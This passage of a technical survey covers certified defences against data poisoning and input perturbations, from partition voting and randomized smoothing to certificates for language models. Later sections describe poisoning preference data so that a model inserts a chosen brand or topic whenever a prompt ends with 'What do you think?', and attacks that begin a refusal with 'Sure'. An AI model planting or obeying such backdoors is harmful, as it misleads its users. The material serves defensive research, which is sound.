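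For a class of $m$ rules, Chornomaz and colleagues choose one rule at random instead of voting over parts. Their learner picks each rule $h$ with probability proportional to $e^{-tL(h)}$, where $L(h)$ is the rule's error on the training data and $t = \sqrt{\ln m/\eta}$. Replacing a fraction $\eta$ of the data changes each $L(h)$ by at most $\eta$, so no rule's probability changes by more than a factor of $e^{2t\eta}$. With 1,000 rules and $\eta = 0.01\%$, this is a change of about 5%. In the same example, choosing at random instead of taking the best rule adds at most 2.6 percentage points to the error on the training data. To cover infinite classes, the proof first selects a finite set of representative rules, which introduces a dependence on the VC dimension.

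The guarantee holds even if the attacker sees the learner's random choices. The learner draws one number between 0 and 1 and predicts label 1 if that number is below the total probability of the rules that vote for 1. If poisoning can raise that probability only from 0.60 to 0.63, the attack changes the prediction only when the number falls between them, which happens 3% of the time. The proof requires that nobody choose the data distribution after seeing the random number. The seed can therefore be public, as long as the learner draws it independently of the data.

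Without an attack, the best error after $n$ examples is roughly $d/n$ when some rule is always right, and the best excess error is roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$ when none is. Replacing $n$ by $1/\eta$ gives the two rates for targeted attacks, $d\eta$ and $\sqrt{d\eta}$. If an attacker knows the target and can corrupt one example in a thousand, a learner can guarantee no more than it could with a thousand clean examples, up to constants and logarithms. Collecting more data does not help if the corrupted fraction stays the same.

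### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposed a similar rule for each test point. Let $n$ be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner can predict the point correctly with a fixed probability. The conjecture is that with $N$ training examples, no defense can withstand more than a constant times $N/n$ insertions and deletions. Beyond that, an attacker who knows the clean distribution can reduce any reasonable learner to guessing.

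Intuitively, if one example in $n$ is poisoned, a random sample of $n$ examples will contain about one poisoned example. Wang and colleagues support this with a general argument about two data distributions that require different predictions. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any event. A learner needs at least about $1/\Delta$ examples to tell the distributions apart, and an attacker who alters an average of $\Delta N$ out of $N$ examples can make samples from one distribution look exactly like samples from the other.

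They proved the conjecture for three kinds of problem. In the easiest, the learner can already sort inputs perfectly into $k$ groups and only has to learn each group's label. This takes on the order of $k$ examples, and poisoning on the order of $1/k$ of the data defeats any defense. In the hardest, the learner must memorize unrelated labels for $m$ inputs, and the same relationship holds with $m$ in place of $k$. In the third, the points in each class follow a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction.

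If the conjecture is true, partition voting is within a constant factor of the best possible per-sample defense. The defender makes $N/n$ parts of $n$ examples each. If the winning class leads by a fixed share of the votes, the half-margin rule certifies a budget proportional to $N/n$. The conjecture does not specify the constant, so it leaves open whether a better method could certify 12 or 200 for the earlier 30–12–8 vote, where the certified budget is 9. It implies that refinements to the voting rule, such as run-offs and overlapping parts, can improve the result only by a constant factor.

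The optimality also requires base models that learn from as few examples as any method could, and nobody knows how few that is for real photographs. Wang and colleagues improved certificates by using AutoAugment, a set of automatic image alterations, to help base models learn from less data. On CIFAR-10, the models reached the same accuracy with half as many images, so the defender could use twice as many parts, and the certified budget roughly doubled at similar certified fractions. On the GTSRB traffic signs, the budget more than tripled. Training took at least three times as many passes through the data.

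One of the two sets of alterations tried on CIFAR-10 came from an earlier search on CIFAR-10 itself. If an attacker could have poisoned the data used for that search, one poisoned example might influence every base model, which would invalidate the certificate. The other set came from ImageNet and also roughly doubled the certified budget, so the improvement does not depend on the CIFAR-10 search.

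The conjecture also suggests that when another defense does better than partition voting, its learner may need less data. Nearest-neighbor classifiers had tolerated more poison than Deep Partition Aggregation in tests where low accuracy was acceptable. When Wang and colleagues used a similar nearest-neighbor method, with the same image features, for the base models, partition voting became about as robust, so the earlier advantage had come from a learner that needed less data.

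### Why per-sample certificates overstate attacks on accuracy

The conjecture is about one known test point. Suya and colleagues argue that both the conjecture and certificates from partition voting can be far too pessimistic about an attacker who only inserts examples and wants to lower overall accuracy. They give two possible reasons. Per-sample certificates let the attacker choose anew for each test point, and they treat a base model as fully controlled after one poisoned example, though inserted examples may do little harm.

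Their results for linear classifiers show how much the second reason can matter. Poisoning does little damage to these classifiers when the classes are far apart, each class varies little, and the attacker can only insert examples from a limited range, but a voting certificate uses none of this information.

Two results on MNIST illustrate the gap between certified robustness and the damage done by known attacks. With 1,200 parts, Finite Aggregation certifies 0% of test images against 600 poisoned examples, or 1% of the training set. The strongest known attack that poisons 3% of the training set lowers the accuracy of a single network trained on the whole set from over 99% to about 90%.

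This comparison does not show that assuming a fresh choice for each prediction causes the gap. A budget of 600 is half the number of parts, which is the largest budget any certificate can cover under full control, so a collective certificate would also be close to zero. Part of the gap may also come from a stronger attack that nobody has found. In Ooi's MNIST experiments, making the attacker choose once gained at most 3.6 points at the budgets reported, so the full-control assumption probably accounts for much more of the pessimism on this dataset.

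## Attacks at test time and attacks between retrainings

Poisoning attackers have to choose one training set for all predictions. Attackers who alter inputs after training usually don't have that limit, and neither do attackers who can poison the data again before the ensemble retrains.

### A separate change for each input

Some of the best-known certificates against test-time attacks also come from a vote. A smoothed classifier adds random noise to an input many times, has a single trained model classify every noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a share $q$ of the copies vote for the winning class. By a standard result that Schuchardt and colleagues build on in their work on localized smoothing, the prediction cannot change if the attacker moves the input by less than

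$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q).$$

$\Phi^{-1}(q)$ is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability $q$, and the distance between two images is the straight-line distance between their pixel values. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $q = 0.9$, $R$ is 0.64. More noise increases $R$ if $q$ stays the same, but it also makes the copies harder to classify, which tends to lower $q$. The defender must estimate $q$ from a sample, so these certificates have a small chance of being wrong, as do those for random bagging.

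An attacker facing $N$ inputs chooses $N$ alterations $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_N$, each no longer than some limit. Let $c_i(\delta_i)$ be 1 if the alteration changes the prediction on input $i$, and 0 otherwise. Each $c_i$ depends only on its own alteration, so

$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_N} \sum_{i} c_i(\delta_i) = \sum_{i} \max_{\delta_i} c_i(\delta_i).$$

$L_{\text{once}}$ and $L_{\text{each}}$ are therefore equal, and the defender loses nothing by counting per-sample certificates.

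### Many predictions from one graph

The equality can fail when several predictions share an input, as in the graph node classifiers that Schuchardt and colleagues certify. The nodes might be scientific papers linked by citations. The attacker alters the nodes' features or connections, and every prediction is made from the same altered network. In a typical two-layer classifier, however, a node's label depends only on nodes within two steps of it.

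Suppose 100 nodes have neighborhoods that don't overlap, and each prediction provably withstands three changes in its neighborhood. An attacker can make ten changes. A per-sample certificate must allow for all ten landing in the same neighborhood, so it certifies none of the predictions. But the attacker needs at least four changes to flip a prediction, so ten can flip at most two, and at least 98 predictions survive.

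Real neighborhoods overlap, so Schuchardt and colleagues search for the worst way to distribute the changes. Let $b_m$ be the number of changes at node $m$, and let $\psi_{nm}$ be 1 if node $m$ is in the neighborhood of node $n$. Let $p_n$ be the smallest number of changes that the per-sample certificate for node $n$ does not cover, and let $t_n$ be 1 if the prediction for that node may change. With a budget of $r$ changes, the program is

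$$\text{maximize } \sum_n t_n \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_m \psi_{nm}\, b_m \ge p_n t_n \ \text{ for every } n, \qquad \sum_m b_m \le r.$$

To save time, they let the unknowns be fractions, which can only overstate the damage.

On Citeseer, a citation network with 2,110 nodes, the collective certificate raised the average certified budget from 7 deleted features to 352, and each calculation took 0.29 seconds. This average weights every budget by the share of nodes certified at that budget, so a few nodes certified at very large budgets can raise it a lot. Results for Cora-ML, another citation network, are easier to interpret. When the attacker could delete both features and connections, the per-sample count certified half of the nodes for up to 6 feature deletions, and the collective certificate for up to 39.

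The method does not help against attackers who can freely add connections. They can link any two nodes, so every node might end up in every neighborhood, which makes the collective certificate no better than the per-sample count.

### Injected nodes

*Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (Lai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives a collective certificate against one kind of attacker who adds connections. This attacker adds new nodes, such as fake accounts in a social network, and can give them any features but only a few connections each.

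The classifier is again smoothed. Each noisy copy of the network omits every connection with probability $p_e$ and every node with probability $p_n$. An injected node can affect a target only in copies where a path between them survives, and the proof assumes that the attacker controls the vote in all of those copies. A direct connection survives with probability $(1-p_e)(1-p_n)$. A prediction is safe if the chance that any path survives is less than half the gap between the vote shares of the top two classes.

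With $p_e = 0.9$ and $p_n = 0.8$, a direct connection survives 2% of the time. If 35 injected nodes all connect to one target, at least one connection survives with probability $1 - 0.98^{35}$, or 51%, which is more than half of any possible gap. This condition therefore cannot certify any single node against 35 injected nodes. The older per-sample certificate that Lai and colleagues use for comparison fails just as abruptly. On Citeseer, it covered all 100 target nodes when the attacker injected 20 nodes and none when the attacker injected 50.

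An attacker with 100 targets has to divide the connections among them. On Citeseer, 140 injected nodes could have four connections each, or 560 in total. If the top two classes are 0.9 apart, changing a prediction takes about 30 direct connections, so 560 are enough to change about 19 of the 100 predictions and leave 81. The collective certificate covered almost the same share, 81.2% of the targets, while the per-sample certificate covered none. The same rough calculation is within half a percentage point of the published results for 20, 50, 100 and 120 injected nodes. The abstract lists the 81.2% under injected nodes equal to 5% of the graph, but 140 nodes are 6.6% of Citeseer.

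Injected nodes can also connect to one another, which makes the exact program too slow for large attacks. Lai and colleagues solve a relaxed version that records only how many other injected nodes each one connects to. It took about a minute for 140 injected nodes, and certified more than a standard relaxation, which reached 73.0%. The relaxation weakens the collective certificate at small budgets. With 20 injected nodes, it covered 97% of the targets, while the per-sample certificate covered all of them. Both certificates are valid, so a defender can compute both and use the better result.

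### Noise that depends on the prediction

Many models do not limit each prediction to one part of the input. A network that labels every pixel of a photograph may use the whole photograph for each label, even if nearby pixels matter most. An ordinary smoothing certificate gives only a radius for each prediction, so it provides no information about which pixels matter most that a collective calculation could use.

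Localized smoothing, the method of Schuchardt and colleagues, adds little noise close to the pixel that the network is labeling and more noise farther away. If $s_{nd}$ is the standard deviation of the noise that the method adds to input value $d$ for prediction $n$, the prediction is safe as long as

$$\sum_d \frac{(x'_d - x_d)^2}{s_{nd}^2} < \left(\Phi^{-1}(q_n)\right)^2.$$

Changes in the low-noise region therefore count for more. Suppose one prediction is about the left half of an image and another is about the right half. For each prediction, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 in its own half and 1 in the other, and 90% of the noisy copies agree. The right-hand side of the inequality is then 1.64. Let $u$ and $v$ be the squared lengths of the attacker's changes to the left and right halves. The left prediction can change only if $16u + v \ge 1.64$, and the right one only if $u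 + 16v \ge 1.64$. An attacker needs a total change of length at least 0.32 to alter either prediction and at least 0.44 to alter both. Between those lengths, neither prediction has a per-sample certificate, but at least one stays the same.

In one test on Pascal-VOC photographs, per-sample certificates from localized smoothing gave no guarantee beyond a distance of 0.45. Combining them in a collective program extended the guarantee to 1.15 for some pixels. The method used a different noise pattern for each of 15 regions in a photograph, so it needed 15 times as many noisy images. When ordinary smoothing had the same total number of images, it did better at most levels of accuracy, and localized smoothing did better only among some of the more accurate models. On Citeseer, localized smoothing gave a better combination of accuracy and robustness even with a fifth as many samples per prediction.

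### One perturbation for every input

An attacker may not have time to compute a new alteration for each input, and so may add the same one, called a universal perturbation, to all of them. This attacker chooses once, so per-sample certificates are valid but can be too pessimistic. Suppose a model misclassifies one image only when it is brightened and another only when it is darkened. Neither prediction is safe on its own, but no single change in brightness makes both wrong.

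The radii from ordinary smoothing cannot capture this conflict, because they contain no information about direction.

*Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) uses the distinction during training. Its method, CITRUS, trains a network against perturbations shared by several inputs instead of the worst perturbation for each input. This restricts the network less and leaves it more accurate on unaltered inputs. CITRUS reached 35.62% certified accuracy against universal perturbations, compared with 1.51% for the best earlier training methods aimed at universal attacks. Those earlier methods were not designed to make networks easy to certify, so the 1.51% may be a poor measure of how well their networks withstand real attacks.

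### A limit on the average change

In every case so far, an attacker who makes one choice for all predictions does at most as much damage as the per-sample count allows. An attacker who only has to keep the average change small can do more damage than that count allows, by leaving difficult inputs unchanged and making larger changes to the others.

Suppose a smoothed classifier with $\sigma = 1$ correctly labels 93.3% of the noisy copies of each of two images, so both predictions have a certified radius of 1.5. An attacker who can move each image by at most 1 cannot change either prediction, but one who can move them by 1 *on average* can move the first by 2 and leave the second alone, which may change the first prediction. Counting the certificates that hold at a distance of 1 gives an accuracy of 100%, but the defender can guarantee only 50% against the second attacker, so the per-sample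 count overstates robustness here rather than understating it.

The defender can still use the radii to bound how many predictions the attacker can change. To change a set of predictions, the attacker has to move each input at least as far as its radius, so the radii in the set cannot add up to more than the total allowance. The defender adds up the radii, starting with the smallest, and counts how many fit within the allowance. In the example, an allowance of 2 covers one radius of 1.5 but not two.

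Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, prove a bound for the whole population. Their classifier labels one noisy copy of each input and takes no vote. Accuracy is then the average chance that a noisy copy gets the right label. Moving an input by a distance $d$ changes that chance by at most

$$\psi(d) = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

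where erf is the error function, a standard function related to the normal curve. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two noise distributions give to any event. The function $\psi$ rises steeply at first and then levels off. For a given average distance, the bound on the damage is therefore largest when the attacker moves every input equally far, and accuracy can fall by at most $\psi(\varepsilon)$ if the average distance is $\varepsilon$.

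For the same two images, $\psi(1)$ is 38.3 percentage points and $\psi(2)$ is 68.3. Moving both images by 1 can lower the average accuracy by at most 38.3 points. Moving only one of them by 2 can lower it by at most half of 68.3, or 34.1. Average accuracy starts at 93.3%, so it cannot fall below 55.0%. With a majority vote, the attacker can do more damage by concentrating on one image, because the prediction is safe up to a distance of 1.5 and may fail completely beyond it.

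In this example, the classifier with one noisy copy loses 6.7 points of accuracy when there is no attack, and its individual predictions have no certificates. But it needs only one run of the model per prediction, and computing one certificate for an entire population took about 25 seconds. On CIFAR-10, Kumar and colleagues could guarantee an accuracy well above that of an undefended model under an attack that skipped the images needing the largest changes.

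### When the ensemble retrains

A poisoning attacker can also choose more than once if the ensemble retrains between predictions. In the earlier example of three photographs, each of the three base models gets a different photo wrong, and an attacker with a budget of one cannot change all three predictions from a single training run. But if the ensemble classifies photo 1 and then retrains on fresh data before it classifies photos 2 and 3, the attacker can change all three predictions by capturing model B for the first run and model A for the second.

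Adding up the worst cases for each training run gives a safe total, just as it does for batches of a test set. If the ensemble retrains on fresh data before every prediction, this is the same as counting per-sample certificates.

If the defender keeps the old data and adds to it, poisoned examples accumulate. The budget then has to cover every change the attacker has made since data collection began, so an attacker who adds a few examples every month will eventually exceed any fixed budget.

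### Limiting when the poisoning happens

A limit on the number of poisoned examples may be unrealistic for data from the internet, because an attacker can post more. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, limit the timing of the attack instead. They assume every example has a date and the attacker cannot backdate anything. *Earliness* is the time from the first poisoned example to the end of data collection, and *duration* is the time from the first poisoned example to the last. If an attacker poisons data from March to May and collection ends in August, the earliness is six months and the duration is three. During the attack, the attacker may insert or remove any number of examples.

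Their defense, temporal aggregation, trains one new base model each month on the data from the last $h$ months. The latest $k$ models vote. An attack that started $\tau$ months ago can affect only the latest $\tau$ models. Let $n^{\text{old}}_c$ be the number of votes for class $c$ among the other $k - \tau$ models. The winner $c$ is safe if

$$n^{\text{old}}_c \ge n^{\text{old}}_{c'} + \tau + \mathbf{1}[c' < c] \quad \text{for every rival } c'.$$

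An attack that lasts $\tau$ months can affect up to $\tau + h - 1$ models in a row, because each month's data goes into $h$ models. The attacker may choose any such stretch of models, so the defender checks every stretch.

Suppose there are seven monthly models, each trained on one month of headlines. The five oldest label a headline "politics" and the two newest label it "travel". An attack that began three months ago can change only one "politics" vote, because the two newest models already vote "travel". "Politics" still wins by four votes to three, so the prediction is certified for an earliness of three months. But a two-month attack could have hit two of the older models and made "travel" win by four votes to three, so the certified duration is only one month.

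With a limit on earliness, the attacker cannot choose which models to corrupt, because they are always the latest ones. Under the full-control assumption, the same attack changes every vulnerable prediction, so a collective certificate for one month's ensemble cannot improve on the per-sample count. With a limit on duration, different predictions may be vulnerable to attacks in different months, so a collective certificate could help. It would also be easy to compute, because an ensemble of 24 models has at most 24 stretches to try. Wang and Feizi report only per-sample results.

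The test used 191,939 HuffPost headlines from 2012 to 2017, in 41 categories. Each month's ensemble classified the next month's headlines. With 24 models, each trained on one month of data, a sizable share of the predictions were provably safe from attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. As before, the limit is half the number of models, so a certificate from 24 models can cover at most 12 months. An attack that started earlier or lasted longer than that could change every prediction.

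The defense requires little extra training for a service that already trains a new model every month. But old models can be out of date. When Wang and Feizi trained a single model on the latest 12 months instead of the latest month, its accuracy fell from 59% to 26% on world news and rose from 52% to 62% on travel. Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 54.1% to 53.2%.

### Attackers who react to every update

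Some models never retrain from scratch but update after each new example, such as a user's rating. An attacker can watch the model change and choose the next poisoned example accordingly. A voting certificate covers this attack if the total number of changes stays within the budget, assuming that the attack doesn't affect what data honest users submit.

The certificate fails if the attacker supplies a fixed share of an endless stream. With 50 parts and 1% poisoned data, the first 5,000 examples include about 50 poisoned ones, which is enough to reach every part.

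Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, certify learners against this kind of attacker without any voting. The learner has parameters $\theta$, and each new example turns them into $\theta'$. With probability $\varepsilon$, the example comes from the attacker, who has seen everything so far and may submit any $z$ from an allowed set. The attacker wants to maximize the long-run average of a loss $\ell(\theta)$. For any suitable function $\lambda$, that average is at most

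$$B = \max_{\theta,\, z} \left\{ \ell(\theta) + \mathbb{E}[\lambda(\theta')] - \lambda(\theta) \right\}.$$

This holds because the loss at each step is at most $B$ minus the expected increase in $\lambda$. Over many steps, the increases add up to the difference between the final and initial values of $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is bounded, this difference divided by the number of steps goes to zero as the steps accumulate, so the long-run average loss is at most $B$. The defender looks for the $\lambda$ that minimizes $B$.

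For example, suppose a learner estimates an average by moving a tenth of the way toward each new number. Honest users always submit 0, and 5% of the numbers come from an attacker who can submit anything from −1 to 1. The loss is the squared error, $\theta^2$. Choosing $\lambda(\theta) = 7.5\,\theta^2$ gives

$$B = \max_{\theta}\left\{-0.425\,\theta^2 + 0.0675\,|\theta| + 0.00375\right\} \approx 0.0064.$$

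An attacker who always submits 1 causes an average squared error of 0.0050, so the certified bound is fairly close to the error an attack can cause.

Bose and colleagues computed such bounds for estimating averages and for linear classifiers. On pairs of image classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, none of the attacks they tried exceeded the bound. They also tested a linear model that predicts how helpful people find a chatbot's answers, a kind of model that developers train on user feedback.

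The guarantee bounds the average loss over a long time. It does not protect any particular prediction, and the loss may exceed the bound for a while. Computing the bound also requires the distribution of the honest data, which a defender rarely knows in advance. Bose and colleagues therefore chose the learning rate and regularization strength using related problems. For a classifier of the digits 1 and 7, for instance, they used certificates for other pairs of digits, such as 4 and 9.

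## Certificates for language models: specific harmful outputs and conversations

A classifier picks from a fixed list of classes, so users usually want a certificate that rules out any change in its answer. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing from tens of thousands of tokens at each step. Most changes to its answer are harmless. Poisoning that turns "You should clean the surface" into "To clean the surface" does no harm, but poisoning that makes the model recommend mixing bleach with ammonia could seriously injure someone.

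Ghitu and Wicker therefore certify two properties. *Stability* means that no attack within the budget can change any token of the answer. *Validity* means that no attack within the budget can make the ensemble produce any output on a list of harmful ones. Stability suits answers in which every detail matters, such as an instruction to add 2.3 grams of a chemical. Validity suits answers that could safely take many forms.

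Forcing a particular new output is at least as hard as forcing any change, so the budget for validity is at least as large as the budget for stability. But a validity certificate covers only the outputs on the list. If the list contains "mix bleach with ammonia" but not "combine ammonia and bleach", an attacker may still be able to force the second.

### How many votes a harmful token needs

As before, base models trained on separate parts of the data vote on the next token, and half the vote margin gives the stability budget. To certify validity, Ghitu and Wicker developed Targeted Partition Aggregation, which computes how many base models an attacker must control to make a chosen token win.

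The cheapest attack takes votes from whichever token is currently in the lead and gives them to the target. Suppose 20 base models vote on what to mix with bleach, and "ammonia" loses all ties:

| | water | vinegar | soap | ammonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 capture | 7 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 captures | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 captures | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The attacker needs six captures to make "ammonia" win, so the validity budget against "ammonia" is five. The stability budget is zero, because moving a single vote from "water" to "vinegar" changes the answer. Comparing "ammonia" only with the leader, "water", would give too small a validity budget. Five captures of "water" voters put "ammonia" ahead of "water" by five votes to three, but "vinegar" then wins with seven.

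In general, let $n_c$ be the number of votes for token $c$, and $t$ the target. If the target loses ties, an attacker with $r$ captures can make it win exactly when

$$\sum_{c \ne t} \max\{0,\; n_c - (n_t + r) + 1\} \;\le\; r,$$

provided that at least $r$ models did not already vote for it. The left side counts the votes that the attacker has to take from rivals to bring all of them below the target's new total.

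Ghitu and Wicker's printed algorithm gives a different number when the target already has votes, because it adds those votes to the number of captures. If the safe token leads the harmful one by five votes to three, two captures are enough to reverse the result, but the printed algorithm gives three or four, depending on how the tokens are numbered. The error disappears when the target starts with no votes, as "ammonia" does here.

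### Why later tokens depend on earlier ones

Each token a language model generates depends on all the tokens before it, so the votes the defender records for the tenth token are valid only if the first nine stay the same.

This is easy to handle for stability. The first token an attack changes follows an unchanged beginning, so the recorded votes for that token still apply. The attacker must overturn one of these recorded votes to change any of the first $L$ tokens, so all of them are stable up to the smallest of their budgets. Suppose the first four tokens have budgets of 6, 4, 1 and 5. The first two are jointly stable up to a budget of 4, but the first three only up to 1. The fourth token's budget of 5 gives no extra protection, because an attacker with two captures can change the third token and thereby the votes for the fourth.

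For validity, the defender gives the base models the prompt and the beginning of the harmful text, then counts the votes for the next harmful token. Ghitu and Wicker again take the smallest number of captures needed at any position, which is safe but very cautious. If the four tokens of a harmful phrase need 2, 3, 1 and 6 captures, this method gives 1. But to get the entire phrase, the attacker must win all four votes with the same captured models, which takes at least 6 captures. A certificate against the complete phrase could therefore use the largest number.

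### Voting on tokens or on phrases

Voting on every token is slow because no base model can start on the next token until all of them have finished the current one and the ensemble has counted their votes. With hundreds of base models, answering quickly requires a lot of hardware.

As an alternative, Ghitu and Wicker let each base model write several tokens by itself and then hold the vote on whole phrases. Each distinct phrase counts as a class, so the same certificates apply. But models may agree on the content and not on the wording. If 15 of 20 base models recommend water in 15 different sentences, no sentence gets more than one vote and the certificate is useless. Ghitu and Wicker suggest phrases of 5 to 20 tokens as a compromise.

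Ghitu and Wicker tested five-token phrases on two small language models, and the guarantees for the first ten tokens were similar to those from token-level voting. For validity, the defender had to prompt each base model only a fifth as many times. Later phrases in the answer were more robust than earlier ones. They also found that the models tended to give stock refusals, which are nearly identical across models. A model that refused every request would get an almost perfect stability certificate, so these figures should be reported with a measure of usefulness.

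### Tool calls with 500 base models

In the largest experiment, a language model with a billion parameters chose which of 150 software tools to use for each request. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned one copy of the model on each part, which took less than two hours on one graphics processor. The ensemble chose the right tool for 67% of test requests, compared with 40% without fine-tuning.

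They treated every other valid tool call as harmful, and the median certificate was 249 poisoned examples, close to the maximum of 250. They describe this as 0.5% of the training data. But their budget counts insertions and deletions, so changing one example counts twice, and the certificate covers only about 124 changed examples, or 0.25%.

When every other tool is on the harmful list, validity is almost the same as stability, so a certificate of 249 means that nearly all 500 base models chose the same tool. That is possible, since they all started from the same pretrained model, but the error in the printed algorithm could also produce such a high figure. For a tool that wins by 300 votes to 200, the formula can give 250, although 51 captures are enough to change the result. The paper doesn't show whether the experiment used the formula as printed, so the median needs checking against the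 raw votes.

The certificate covers only poisoning of the fine-tuning data and assumes that nobody poisoned the pretrained model. The ensemble took 150 seconds to answer one request on a single processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the ensemble about six times faster, but reduced its accuracy to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

### Preference training with 20 base models

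Ghitu and Wicker also certified preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers that people have ranked. They used a public dataset of such pairs that Anthropic had collected to make models helpful and harmless. They split it into 20 parts and trained three language models with one to four billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the first token is provably safe when each prompt is certified separately.

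| Model | Budget | Stability, majority vote | Stability, run-off | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 1 | 94.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| OLMo-1B | 5 | 70.2 | 96.3 | 99.1 |
| OLMo-1B | 9 | 45.5 | 62.0 | 54.8 |
| Gemma2-2B | 1 | 86.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma2-2B | 5 | 45.2 | 90.6 | 98.5 |
| Gemma2-2B | 9 | 9.6 | 42.4 | 26.2 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 1 | 91.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 5 | 67.4 | 94.8 | 95.6 |
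| Qwen1.5-4B | 9 | 22.5 | 53.9 | 38.6 |

Run-off voting helps far more here than it did on images, probably because votes for the next token spread over many alternatives and the run-off uses these scattered votes to decide between the top two. The validity column uses the printed algorithm's method, so the algorithm's error may affect those figures too.

The first token matters because many attacks work by replacing the start of a refusal with "Sure". But the protection doesn't last long into the rest of the answer. With OLMo-1B and a majority vote, the stable stretch averaged 6.1 tokens at a budget of 1 and 0.5 at a budget of 9. The run-off raised these averages to 8.1 and 0.8. For validity, Ghitu and Wicker report 20.8 and 9.2 tokens, but their formula uses the last position at which the next harmful token is blocked, so these figures may not describe unbroken stretches.

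They also attacked the models by poisoning about 10% of the preference data, so that a model would mention a chosen brand, person or topic whenever a prompt ended with "What do you think?" At that rate every part contains poison, so no certificate applies. Voting still seemed to help. The most successful attack, on OLMo-1B, succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% of the time against the ensemble. Lighter training may explain part of the difference, since each base model received 250 training steps and the single model received 5,000.

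### The program for conversations

Suppose a poisoned model recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, and the user asks, "Are you sure?" The attack succeeds only if the model keeps giving harmful answers. The attacker has to win several votes with the same set of captured base models, so a collective certificate suits this kind of attack. Ghitu and Wicker adapt Chen and colleagues' integer program to find how many prompts one attack can make the model answer harmfully.

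The printed validity program repeats the two mistakes in the stability program. It counts only captured models that had already voted for the harmful token, when it should count only those that had not, and it treats changed prompts as safe.

The reversed condition matters a lot here because base models seldom vote for a harmful token before an attack. In the bleach example, none of the 20 base models votes for "ammonia", so the printed program would find no successful attack at any budget, even though six captures are enough for one.

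Even with the condition corrected, the program would miss some attacks. It adds up the votes that the attacker needs to take from all the leading tokens and compares the total with a single threshold. Suppose 20 base models cast six votes for "water", six for "vinegar" and one each for eight other tokens. An attacker who captures seven of those last eight models can give "ammonia" seven votes, enough to win. The program would miss this attack because it would score it at 7, below the threshold of 7⅓.

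A sound program checks the harmful token against every rival separately. Let $a_j$ be 1 if the attacker captures base model $j$, and $z_i$ be 1 if the attack makes the harmful token $t_i$ win on prompt $x_i$. With $f_j$ for the vote of model $j$ and $n_i$ for the vote counts, the solver has to

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximize} \quad & \sum_i z_i \\
\text{subject to} \quad & \sum_j a_j \le r, \\
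& \sum_j a_j\left(\mathbf{1}[f_j(x_i) \ne t_i] + \mathbf{1}[f_j(x_i) = c]\right) \ge \left(n_i(c) - n_i(t_i) + \mathbf{1}[c < t_i]\right) z_i \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and } c \ne t_i, \\
& \text{all unknowns equal to 0 or 1.}
\end{aligned}
$$

An attacker can break stability by getting one rival to overtake the winner, but to break validity, the attacker must get the harmful token to beat all of its rivals at once. If the maximum is smaller than the number of turns, no attack within the budget can produce the harmful text in every turn.

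The defender must also collect the votes on "Are you sure?" from base models that have already seen the harmful first answer, because each turn of a conversation includes the earlier ones. The stability program can't be fixed this way. Once an attack changes the first answer, the second question belongs to a different conversation, and the recorded votes no longer apply. For stability, a conversation is therefore one long text, and its certificate is the smallest budget of any token in it.

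The published collective results use batches of 100 test prompts, not the turns of a conversation. For OLMo-1B at a budget of 9, the collective certificate raised first-token stability from 45.5% to 46.3% and first-token validity from 54.8% to 99.0%. A program with the reversed condition would give validity figures close to 100%, so the gain in validity is not evidence of robustness until someone reproduces it with a sound program.

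The stability figures have a different problem. At a budget of 9, the collective figure is lower than the per-sample figure for Gemma2-2B (9.4% against 9.6%) and Qwen1.5-4B (22.1% against 22.5%). This cannot happen if both certificates are exact and cover the same prompts. The collective percentages for OLMo-1B and Gemma2-2B all correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 700, while the per-sample percentages do not, so Ghitu and Wicker probably used different prompts for the two certificates. If so, the small gains in stability don't measure the benefit of the collective certificate either.

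### Adapting a model with a few examples

Developers often adapt a large pretrained model with only a few labeled examples. Splitting 10 examples per class among the base models would leave each with almost nothing to learn from. LeFCert, a method by Lai and colleagues, uses distances instead of votes. It builds on models such as CLIP, which turn images and text into lists of numbers that can be compared.

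To classify an image, LeFCert measures its distance to every labeled example of a class, drops the $M$ largest and $M$ smallest distances, and adds up the rest. It then adds a term based on how far the image and the examples are from a short text description of the class, such as "A photo of a cat". LeFCert predicts the class with the lowest total.

Leaving out the text term, suppose each class has five examples and $M$ is 1. The distances to the cat examples are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and those to the dog examples are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. After trimming, cat scores 0.9 and dog 2.4, so cat wins. An attacker who alters one cat example can at worst replace the smallest distance with a large one. Trimming then removes the large distance and 0.2, leaving 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, which add up to 1.2. Altering one dog example can lower dog's score only to 2.1. Cat wins in both cases, so the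 prediction is safe against one altered example. If the attacker alters two cat examples, trimming removes only one of them. The distance measure cannot exceed 2, so cat's score could rise to 0.4 + 0.5 + 2 = 2.9, and dog could win.

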